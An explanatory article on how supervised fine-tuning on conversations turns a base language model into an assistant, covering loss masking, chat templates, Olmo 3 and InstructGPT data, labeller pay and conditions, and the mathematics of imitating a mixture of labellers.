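# Supervised fine-tuning on conversations: how language models learn an assistant persona by imitation

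## From a text predictor to an assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations turns a language model that continues text into an assistant that responds to requests. Developers collect example conversations between a user and an assistant, then train the model to produce similar responses. Paid writers produce some of the examples, and other language models now produce many of them. Most public chat assistants have gone through some version of this step, usually followed by further training.

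### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into these tokens. A common word is usually one token, a rare word takes several, and punctuation marks and line breaks have their own. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) use a tokenizer derived from OpenAI's cl100k, a list of roughly 100,000 tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

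For any sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token on the list as the one that comes next. Take the text "The kettle is on the", with invented numbers: the network might assign 0.6 to "stove", 0.2 to "hob", and spread the remaining 0.2 over everything else. During training the text comes from an existing document, so the document itself supplies the right answer. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the token that really came next, added up over the whole document:

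$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the document continues with "stove", the loss on this token is 0.51; if it continues with "hob", the loss is 1.61. An optimisation procedure then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text.

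Pre-training is this exercise on a huge body of general text, and it produces a base model. The task is harder than it sounds. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?" requires some procedure for long multiplication, and that continuing the record of a chess game requires the rules of chess. Fiction requires an understanding of people. The paper includes a short story completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. Writing a plausible ending requires keeping track of what each of them wants and knows.

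A base model can have all this ability and still be a poor assistant. Suppose someone types "What is the capital of Australia?" On the web, a question like that often appears in a quiz or school worksheet, where the next line is another question. The model may therefore continue with "What is the capital of New Zealand? What is the capital of Fiji?" (an invented example), which is a good prediction but doesn't answer the question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, makes the general point that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

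Careful prompting closes part of the gap. If the text before the question reads like a transcript of a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is another helpful answer. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Askell and colleagues placed fourteen such conversations before the user's request. The prompt narrows down what kind of document the network is continuing, without changing the network's parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters themselves, so that helpful answers are likely even without the fourteen conversations.

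### A conversation as training data

Ouyang and colleagues use "labeller" to mean a person the developer pays to write or judge example responses. A demonstration is a response that a labeller writes for the model to imitate. For example, if a user asks, "Can I freeze cooked rice?", the labeller, writing as the assistant, might reply, "Yes. Cool it quickly, freeze it the same day, and reheat it until it is steaming hot."

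The training file stores this as a single string. The user's question comes first, followed by the assistant's reply, each between a marker that opens that speaker's turn and one that closes it. The model is still trained to predict the next token, as with any other document. Unlike in pre-training, usually only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss, so the question about rice serves as context and the model isn't trained to write such questions. The closing marker after the reply normally counts too, which is how the model learns to stop.

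After training, a chat program uses the same format to generate replies. It puts the user's message between the user markers, opens the assistant's turn, and lets the network continue the transcript until the closing marker appears. The program then shows this continuation to the user as the answer.

The markers are tokens that do not appear in the ordinary text the network was trained on, and they can cause problems. Ettinger and colleagues tried mixing conversations with markers into a late phase of base-model training. The resulting models wrote the markers into their own output, and their score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. When the same layout was written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The models could probably still do the arithmetic, since the main problem was that the scoring program could no longer find their answers. The team removed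 the markers from this phase and saved them for SFT. This small case illustrates how literal this kind of learning is, since the models learned to reproduce the transcript's markers along with its content.

### The stages of training

In 2025 and 2026, the usual order of training is pre-training, then SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Everything after pre-training is called post-training. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), which proposes a common formulation for the whole sequence, describes current pipelines as increasingly elaborate. Commercial developers disclose only parts of their pipelines, but Ai2 published the data, code and intermediate versions of Olmo 3, so anyone can inspect its stages.

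The larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. The mix was about 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code, with 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined. A second phase, called "midtraining", added 100 billion tokens with a heavy share of mathematics, code and question-answering. A third phase used another 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, to increase the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. The resulting model is Olmo 3 Base.

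For the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct, the everyday chat assistant in the Olmo 3 family, the team assembled 2,152,112 prompts with responses. About 302,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. Others were mathematics problems, programming tasks, requests to use software tools, and prompts for training safe behaviour.

**Preference training** uses judgements that one response is better than another. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Olmo 3 uses a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Its DPO training used 259,922 prompts, and human judges had little role in choosing the better responses. In many pairs, the response from a large model counts as better and the one from a very small model counts as worse.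 In others, GPT-4.1 acted as the judge.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an example response to copy. A program checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. Olmo 3's version also includes general chat, where another language model grades the responses.

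The training stages require very different amounts of compute. Producing the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a sibling of Instruct that writes out long reasoning before it answers, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Post-training took nine of those days, and one SFT run needed a quarter of the processors for 36 hours. The stages also improve different abilities. Most of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's instruction-following was in place before preference training began. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it scored 87.7 after SFT and 88.8 at the end of training. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 8.2 to 57.9 over the same period.

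The SFT examples for Instruct may not account for all of that, because the stages don't always follow the listed order in practice. Instruct's SFT started from Olmo 3 Think, which had already been through its own SFT, rather than from the base model. Starting there raised the average score of a trial version from 44.5 to 47.8. A third model, RL-Zero, skips SFT and preference training and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3*, Ai2's announcement of the models, presents these as separate paths from one base. The standard order is still the usual one. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a later open model, lists pre-training, midtraining, long-context extension, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that sequence.

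The line between base model and assistant has also blurred. Strictly, a base model has had no training to act as an assistant, but Olmo 3's midtraining mix contains about 6 billion tokens of instructions with responses and about 8 billion tokens of step-by-step reasoning, nearly all of it generated by other models. A trial mix without this material gave a weaker base model (48.8 against 50.7 on the team's average). To decide which web pages to keep or repeat, Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier whose examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations, so a page that read somewhat like a chatbot's answer had a better chance of getting into pre-training. Anyone who compares Olmo 3 Base with Olmo 3 Instruct to measure what SFT adds is therefore starting from a model already trained on many assistant-style responses.

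### The persona and the network

SFT trains the network to write one side of a dialogue. The assistant persona is the character who speaks on that side. It has a name, opinions, and a temperament, which may be patient or curt, cautious or bold. Marks and colleagues distinguish three things that people conflate in everyday speech: the language model, the character they call "the Assistant", and the AI assistant, meaning the deployed product, which uses the language model to produce the character's words.

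The network can write many characters. If a user asks for a story with a villain, the same parameters produce the villain's threats and then the assistant's friendly offer to revise them. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, written for general readers, compares the assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology people can sensibly discuss although he never existed. Similarly, "the assistant is modest about its abilities" can be true of the character, but it doesn't establish anything about the network, which may have abilities the character denies having.

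How separate the network is from the character it plays is open to dispute. The persona selection model, the view that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a network learned in pre-training, depends on this separation. Its proponents are unsure whether the character accounts for everything the system does, or whether training also gives the network something like aims of its own. The distinction is useful for describing SFT data either way, because the examples are lines that people or models wrote for a character.

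According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from inside the team, the recipes for both Olmo 3 Instruct and Think are "distilled" from a range of leading language models, which means that the training data consist largely of other assistants' outputs. To replace those models' identities with Olmo's, Ettinger and colleagues filtered out responses that mentioned other developers and added 290 prompts about Olmo's own identity to a Think training set of about 2.3 million examples. The name was easy to replace, but the sentences around it still came from models such as DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, which were themselves products of post-training. The network trained on those sentences had also already learned from trillions of words by people who were not playing an assistant, which raises the question of whom or what an assistant is imitating.

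## How labellers write the examples

When people write the demonstrations, the assistant first learns to imitate those writers. For InstructGPT, they were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI found through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data. Much of the industry now works differently, but Ouyang and colleagues described their process in enough detail to follow a single demonstration from the prompt to the training file.

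### From prompt to training file

The labellers had to write the first prompts themselves because few users typed requests at the start of the project. Users were working with GPT-3, a base model, and wrote openings for it to continue, such as a list of baby names that broke off after "3." They rarely typed anything like "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", one of the researchers' fictional examples of user prompts.

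Labellers wrote some prompts for any task they could think of. Other prompts gave an instruction with several worked examples, such as judging the mood of a tweet, followed by tweets marked "Positive" or "Negative". Labellers based a third kind on the uses people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. A separate labeller first reworded the applications as vague tasks to keep the applicants anonymous.

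OpenAI trained a first InstructGPT model on this material and released it in beta in early 2021. Users then sent real requests through the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, which displayed a notice that their prompts might be used for training. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most about 200 prompts from each organisation, and filtered out personal information.

Labellers wrote about 89% of the prompts in the SFT training set (11,295 of 12,725), and the other 1,430 came from customers. The total overstates how much labellers wrote, because an instruction with several worked cases could yield several training examples. The team could hide the answer to a different case each time and leave the rest as context. This helps explain why the demonstrations are so short. The median demonstration is 18 tokens long for labeller-written prompts, with a quarter at nine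 tokens or fewer, and 39 tokens long for customers' prompts.

The labeller who answers the career question sees only the prompt and can't ask whether the user is bored, exhausted or hoping to change profession. OpenAI told labellers to infer the user's intention as best they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Labellers marked about 5% of the SFT training prompts as ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller's reading may differ from what the user meant. When it does, the demonstration trains the model to answer the question as the labeller understood it.

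The labelling instructions partly specify how a reply should sound. The ones that Ouyang and colleagues printed come from the final evaluations, in which labellers judged the finished models' responses, but they give a fair idea of the assistant OpenAI wanted. It writes clearly, doesn't ramble, and answers the question the user meant to ask. It doesn't assume that "football" means American football. If a question rests on a false premise, such as why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it corrects the premise instead of replying that the matter is unclear. It treats people kindly and doesn't promote illegal activity. In borderline cases, labellers were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive "from a customer assistant who is trying to help you". This describes a character, and labellers had to fill in the rest of it from their own idea of good service.

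While producing the training data, labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, the qualities Ouyang and colleagues say they really cared about. Training for harmlessness would have required deciding when the model should refuse, and the team left those decisions for later work. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would turn down innocent requests. The resulting models followed most instructions even when that could cause harm, and the team calls this perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

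### Checking the labellers

OpenAI did most of its checking of labellers before they wrote any training examples. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and researchers compared these choices with their own. Candidates also replied to a few sensitive prompts, and researchers scored the replies from 1 to 7. The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement and a score of 6, though the final choice was partly subjective. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech for, and used the answers to build a team that covered a broad range.

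Most of this tested how well labellers handled sensitive content, which they rarely had to do when writing demonstrations, since they marked only 0.9% of the SFT training prompts as sensitive. The skill was more useful when they ranked responses, where the share was 6.9%.

Training labellers, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same two sources without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not produce a team that agreed more. Researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed about 73% of the time. All these figures measure agreement on choices between existing responses. Two people who each write five ideas for reviving a stale career will produce different lists, both of which may be good, and the agreement rates don't show which list a model should copy.

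The researchers also influenced the replies by writing the instructions, revising them as the project went on, and answering questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe the models as aligned to their own preferences as well as the labellers'. Both groups worked mainly in English. A language identification program classified over 96% of the dataset as English, but the true share may exceed 99% because the program made mistakes.

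### Volunteers and employees

Companies often keep their labellers' examples private. In 2023 a group of open-source developers set out to collect a public equivalent from unpaid volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages.

The project split the work into small tasks. One volunteer wrote a question, another replied as the assistant, and a third might continue as the user. Others rated the messages and ranked competing replies. A question could have more than one reply, and the conversation could continue from each, so the conversations form trees. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 contain only an opening prompt. Writing questions was popular, but answering them often required research, so the website gave more points for answers, and extra points for answers that other volunteers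 ranked highly. Moderators had a "Trollboard" listing the users who received the most complaints.

The 10,968 completed trees contain 92,365 messages. The collection is large compared with InstructGPT's, but the message count overstates its size. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) counted 22,079 English prompts after extracting the user's side of the released conversations and removing duplicates.

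Unlike OpenAI, the project published its full rules for writing replies, which specify much of the assistant's character. Contributors should be friendly, stay polite with rude users, and state only what credible sources support. They should keep replies concise, explain jargon, and format long answers with Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. If someone asks for the assistant's opinion, the contributor should give at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them. If the user insists, the contributor should explain that the assistant has no personal opinions by default. For example, a volunteer with firm views on nuclear power would still write that the assistant has no opinion on it.

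Under the guidelines, contributors should preferably respond to dangerous topics with warnings rather than refusals. Kilcher and colleagues compare this to informed consent, in which a person hears the risks and then decides. Contributors could refuse requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content, but they were not to dodge other questions. The developers found that models trained on the conversations followed the guidelines closely, but gave no figure. A few very active users wrote a large share of the messages, so their habits influence the data more than one would expect from the total number of volunteers.

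The software company Databricks says thousands of its employees wrote the more than 15,000 prompts and responses in its Dolly dataset. Seven of the eight categories they wrote for came from the InstructGPT paper, so the dataset inherited OpenAI's idea of what people want from an assistant, although it was meant to be independent. Employees were told not to use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia. They also answered each other's questions, choosing ones they could reasonably expect to get right. Search Engine Journal reports that Databricks ran a contest to encourage contributions and wanted a dataset with no ties to ChatGPT or other sources with restrictive licences.

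Examples written by people can still contain careless mistakes. According to Databricks's file history, a maintainer later deleted Dolly entries in which the response was identical to the instruction. The contributors also lacked variety, as Ali Ghodsi, the company's chief executive, acknowledged. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), he describes them as close to 5,000 mostly male employees of a technology company in 40 countries, with "very few doctors, very few musicians".

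### The move to specialists

The shortage of doctors matters because a fluent writer can produce a reassuring reply about a rash without knowing whether it is correct. OpenAI dealt with this in 2022 by telling labellers that they should generally skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for. By 2025 developers were paying for that expertise, and Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among the companies that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help AI laboratories.

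The most detailed account of this work is Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Dzieza traces the hiring of professionals to a worry that progress had stalled. Training on graded replies had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was the exception, because software can check automatically whether code runs. No comparable check exists for a legal memo or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write the tests.

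Such a test is called a rubric, a checklist of what a good response must contain. For the question about freezing cooked rice, a rubric might require the response to say that the rice should cool quickly, and penalise it for leaving out reheating. Other workers grade the rubrics, or use them to grade chatbots' responses. Workers also still write demonstrations, now called "golden outputs", which are ideal responses to prompts. Some must also explain every step towards the golden output in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. The developer can then train a model on this "reasoning trace" as well as on the answer.

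One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former journalist he calls Katya, joined a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal responses and detailed criteria for them. Each task took several hours, whereas the typical InstructGPT demonstration was 18 tokens long and could have taken a minute to write.

Developers also want prompts that their models can't yet handle, which workers call "stumpers". Even experts find these hard to write. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report by Dagens PS on pay in the industry, cites an interview with Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for Surge AI. He said that he writes problems he expects no model to solve for two years, and then the latest ChatGPT solves them in half an hour. For larger projects, Mercor asks groups of professionals to play a team at an imaginary company and produce a hundred or more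 emails, forecasts and slides. A second team uses this material to set problems for a model, then writes the rubrics and golden outputs.

### Pay and conditions

Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, and puts its own average at $111, according to Dagens PS. Poets can earn up to $150 an hour, according to *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. The average for AI trainers across the industry is far lower, about $31, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Dagens PS also mentions workers who say they earn as little as three euros an hour.

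An hourly rate is a poor guide to income when the hours are uncertain. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each per day, or a little over an hour's work at the advertised average rate. This estimate is rough, because both figures come from the company and the average may not reflect the current mix of jobs, but it fits what workers describe.

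Katya's first project paused two days after she started and ended a few days later. On the next one, tasks arrived at short notice and people rushed to claim them before they ran out. Dzieza also reports that about 5,000 people lost a project tagging Instagram videos for $21 an hour and were then offered the same work for $16. Monitoring software recorded what workers did on their computers, and they could lose pay for time it classed as unproductive. One man switched it off while he read instructions, working unpaid to stay within the target time. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she exceeded it.

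Other workers are content. A doctor in the Swedish report says the hourly pay matches his medical salary. An automotive journalist, laid off after more than 20 years, told the Wall Street Journal that criticising AI-written articles had improved his own writing. Journalists don't interview a random sample, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk. In OpenAI's own survey of InstructGPT labellers, 17 of 19 respondents agreed their pay was fair, but they may have been less willing to complain to the organisation that paid them, and about half the team did not reply.

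Working conditions can affect what labellers write. InstructGPT's labellers could ask the researchers training the model about difficult cases. Mercor's contractors often know the developer only as "the client", and some told Dzieza that managers gave contradictory instructions or told them to use their judgement. Writers in that position have to guess what kind of assistant they are writing for, and have less time to do it.

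### Labellers who use chatbots

Tight deadlines also tempt labellers to let a chatbot do the writing. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) studied how common this was among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers were asked to summarise the abstracts of 16 medical papers. The researchers recorded keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text, and trained a classifier to tell synthetic summaries from human ones. Using both, they estimated that workers had used language models for 33–46% of the summaries.

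That estimate covers one task on one platform, and the workers had not passed the kind of screening that OpenAI or Mercor uses. Summarising an abstract is also easy to hand to a chatbot. But the researchers warn that the same is likely for any writing task whose instructions fit into a prompt. Writing a demonstration is such a task, because the labeller starts with a prompt and writes the reply that a chatbot would give.

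The evidence that specialists use AI to do this work comes from individual cases, so it can't show how common the practice is. Mercor bans the use of AI and gives the ban as one reason for its monitoring software. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. Dzieza spoke to a retail expert whose target time for writing a prompt that would stump a model fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt that they could not answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

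OpenAssistant's volunteers had less reason to take shortcuts, but some also posted ChatGPT's replies. The organisers banned people who did this and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", though they concede that this can't have caught everything. The search could also have flagged replies that volunteers wrote themselves, because the guidelines told them to remind users, on risky subjects, that the assistant is a language model and may be wrong.

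"Human-written" describes how a developer commissioned the text, and its reliability depends on when and how the work was done. It is probably close to the truth for InstructGPT, whose labellers finished before ChatGPT existed. For later collections it needs evidence, such as keystroke records, because a ban on chatbot use shows only what the developer asked for. Phrase filters remove replies in which a chatbot names itself but leave its more general habits of tone and structure. A new assistant can pick up those habits from a dataset that its developers believe people wrote, because the loss is calculated the same way whether a labeller composed a reply or pasted it.

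## What the training step copies

A labeller's reply influences the network only through the loss. What the network learns from the reply therefore depends on which tokens the training program includes in the loss, and on how it changes the parameters to make those tokens more likely.

### The template and the mask

The markers around each turn come from a chat template, a short piece of code that takes a list of messages, each labelled with a role, and writes them out in order. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) prints a typical template, which puts the name of the role after each opening marker. Besides the user and assistant roles, the template has a "system" role for text the user normally doesn't see, such as instructions or the current date. In Lambert's example, the system message tells the assistant to answer in the style of a pirate.

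Different developers use different markers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that anyone who trains one model on another's conversations must rewrite every turn in the template of the model being trained. Otherwise, that model is trained on a format it will never receive in use.

The training program then builds a mask, a list with one entry for each token. The entry is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't. In the example about freezing cooked rice, the question gets zeros, and the reply and its closing marker get ones. The loss is then

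$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $m_t$ is the mask entry for token $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before that token. This is the pre-training loss with one extra factor. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an early comparison of open datasets for this kind of training, used the same formula.

Tokens with a zero in the mask are still part of the network's input. The probability that the reply opens with "Yes" depends on the question, so training also changes how the network processes the question in ways that make the reply more likely.

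Developers differ on which replies in a long conversation a model should learn from. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), one version of Mellum 2 learns from every assistant turn. Another version, which reasons in writing before it answers, learns only from the final turn and its reasoning. The developers cut each conversation off after successive assistant turns to get up to five training examples from it.

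The mask matters more when the assistant uses tools. A conversation in which it searches the web may consist mostly of retrieved pages, which the assistant reads but shouldn't write. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains a model to examine images by writing code, masks the tools' output along with the user's messages. If the tools' output counted toward the loss, Verma explains, the model would learn to make up search results instead of calling the search tool, and the loss would still fall smoothly. He also describes a fault in the template for Qwen3.5, a family of open models, which lacks the tags that a common training library uses to find the assistant's words. Some versions of the library stop with an error, but others return a mask of zeros, which excludes every token, so training finishes but the model learns nothing.

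### One update

Take the first token of the reply about rice. Suppose the base model has read the question and the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and gives these invented probabilities: 0.4 to "It", 0.3 to "Can", 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No". "Can" would begin another question, as on a worksheet. The network computes a score $z_k$ for each token $k$, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is

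$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = \text{the labeller's token}]$$

where the last term is 1 for the token that the labeller wrote and 0 for all others. The labeller wrote "Yes", so its slope is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The slopes for the other tokens equal their probabilities. Gradient descent moves each score against its slope, which raises "Yes" and lowers every alternative, the likeliest ones most. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, "Yes" rises from 0.20 to 0.43, while "It" falls to 0.26, "Can" to 0.22 and "No" to 0.09.

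Real training can't adjust the scores directly. It works backwards through the network to find how each parameter affected them, averages the results over a batch of conversations, and makes a small change to each parameter it is training. The *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025) describes starting SFT with steps a tenth as large as in pre-training. Because the same parameters handle every prompt, an update from the rice question also makes direct answers to other prompts more likely.

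The update does not depend on whether the reply is true or kind. If the labeller had written "No", the same formula would have raised the probability of "No".

### When the user's words count

If a developer leaves out the mask, these updates also apply to the user's messages, and the network learns to write questions as well as answers. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reverses the mask so that only the user's turns count, which produces a model that simulates the user. The training data include an extra token that marks when the user ends the conversation, which an assistant never has to learn to do.

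It is less clear whether training on both sides harms the assistant. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, used training data with short replies and varied the weight on the prompt's tokens between 0 and 1. Weights between 0.01 and 0.5 gave better results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, while weights near 1 worked better for long answers. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, gave the instructions full weight. This helped most when long instructions came with short replies, or when there were few examples. In the best case it more than doubled the score on AlpacaEval 1.0, an automated test of chat responses. They attribute the gain to less overfitting (the model memorised less of a small dataset), but they don't propose the method as a general replacement.

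*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) tested the choice more broadly, with five models, three datasets and five benchmarks. A low to moderate weight on the prompt worked best, and models trained that way were also better starting points for preference training. All this suggests that full masking often lowers performance somewhat. But benchmark scores don't measure whether a model has picked up its users' habits, and developers who want to control what the assistant writes have a reason to keep the mask.

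### A mixture of labellers

Suppose ten labellers each answer the request "Can you write a rude poem about my landlord?" Six replies open with "Sure" and three with "Certainly", and all nine go on to a poem. The tenth opens with "No" and declines.

Averaged over the ten replies, the slope for each opening is the probability the network gives it minus its share of the data. All three slopes are zero only when the network gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6, "Certainly" 0.3 and "No" 0.1. Otherwise, training keeps pushing the probabilities towards those shares.

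The same holds for whole replies. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the data contain reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The average loss on that prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the labellers' replies are, and no change to the network can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the network's distribution is from the distribution of those replies. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. Minimising the loss therefore means matching the distribution of the data.

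That distribution has as many sources as there are labellers. If labeller $i$ writes a share $w_i$ of the replies and gives reply $y$ with probability $p_i(y \mid x)$, the best possible network satisfies

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(y \mid x)$$

This is a mixture of labellers rather than a compromise between them. In the landlord example, the model writes a rude poem nine times in ten and declines the other time. A compromise might be a mildly rude poem with an apology attached, which none of the ten labellers wrote. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares asking an AI to asking the "average data labeler", which fits this result only if "average" means a labeller picked at random.

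Even a perfect network can't reduce the loss to zero. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its average loss on the opening word is 0.90, because nobody can predict which labeller will answer. The divergence penalizes a network severely for giving almost no probability to something a labeller wrote, but only mildly for spreading some probability over things that none of them wrote. A network that can't match the data exactly will therefore tend to spread its probability too widely.

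Some datasets are much more predictable than others. Thinking Machines' *Chat SFT*, a recipe for fine-tuning a small base model, reports a test loss of 1.788 per token on No Robots, a set of human-written conversations, and 0.50 on Tulu 3, most of which other models wrote. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.17 and 0.61 for the correct token. Human writing may be harder to predict, but the comparison is rough because Tulu 3 also contains mathematics and code, and its training run had over twelve times as many steps.

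Datasets rarely contain ten replies to one request, so the network has to pool similar requests. A refusal about a landlord might affect its replies about a boss or a neighbour, and the formula doesn't determine how far that influence reaches. The mixture also depends on how the developer averages the loss. With a plain sum over tokens, a reply of 100 tokens contributes ten times as many terms as one of 10 tokens, which gives wordy labellers more influence over the shared parameters. Megrez2's developers instead divide each turn's loss by its length, and report that this improves accuracy in long conversations. But dividing by length also changes the best fit. If the nine poems have 100 tokens each and the refusal has 10, the refusal's opening word counts ten times as much as each poem's, and the best-fit probability of "No" rises from 0.10 to 0.53, although only one labeller in ten refused.

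### From probabilities to a reply

A trained network gives probabilities, and the chat program still has to choose words from them. Most programs let the developer set a temperature $T$, which changes the probabilities before the program draws a token:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the program draws from the learned probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and as the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks it. The openings for the landlord's poem come out as follows.

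| Opening | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1 |
| "Certainly" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "No" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

The lone refuser's response has a 10% probability at temperature 1 and 0% in the last column, though the network's parameters are the same in both. An assistant can therefore sound far more uniform than the people who wrote its examples, even if training copied their variety perfectly.

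A program that always chooses the likeliest token can still go against the majority of labellers. Suppose 40% of them open with "No", 35% with "Sure" and 25% with "Certainly". The 60% who are willing to write the poem are split between two openings, so "No" is the likeliest token and the program refuses every time.

The opening of a reply also affects everything after it, because it carries information about who is writing. In an invented example, plain labellers write 70% of the replies and open with "Certainly" 10% of the time, while effusive labellers write the other 30% and open with it 80% of the time. Plain labellers' "Certainly" replies then make up 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% of all replies, and effusive labellers' make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. If a reply opens with "Certainly", the probability that its writer is effusive therefore rises from 30% to 24/31, or about 77%.

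A network that predicts the next token well has to behave as if it had made this calculation, even if it contains no explicit list of labellers. In general, it weights each labeller by how well that labeller's habits fit the reply so far:

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_i w_i(x, y_{<t}) \, p_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad w_i(x, y_{<t}) \propto w_i \, p_i(y_{<t} \mid x)$$

If effusive writers follow "Certainly" with an exclamation mark 90% of the time and plain writers do so 20% of the time, an exclamation mark raises the effusive share again, to 0.94. A mixture of many people can thus produce a reply that reads as if one person wrote it. The same reasoning can apply to character traits.

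It also means that the choice of first word can greatly reduce a group's influence. If the program always opens with "Sure", which the plain writers prefer, the effusive writers' share of the rest of the reply falls from 0.30 to about 0.09.

### How small errors grow

During training, the network always continues text that a labeller wrote, but in use it continues its own. Suppose it begins the answer about rice with "Yes. Leave it on the counter overnight." A competent labeller would not have written that, so the demonstrations contain no example of how to recover from it, and the network may continue with similar bad advice.

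Researchers in robotics knew this problem well before chatbots. Learning to act by predicting an expert's next action is called behaviour cloning, and SFT is a case of it in which each action is a token. A car that learns to steer this way may drift slightly towards the verge, where its human teacher never drove, and then steer worse because the view is unfamiliar. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound, because the learner's own actions determine what it sees next. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give a simplified form of the bound:

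$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the total penalty for mistakes, $\hat\pi$ is the learner, $\pi^*$ is the expert, $T$ is now the number of steps rather than a temperature, and $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate on the expert's own path. $T$ is squared because an error can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil all the remaining steps. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated errors would add a penalty of 0.2 on average, but the bound allows 40.

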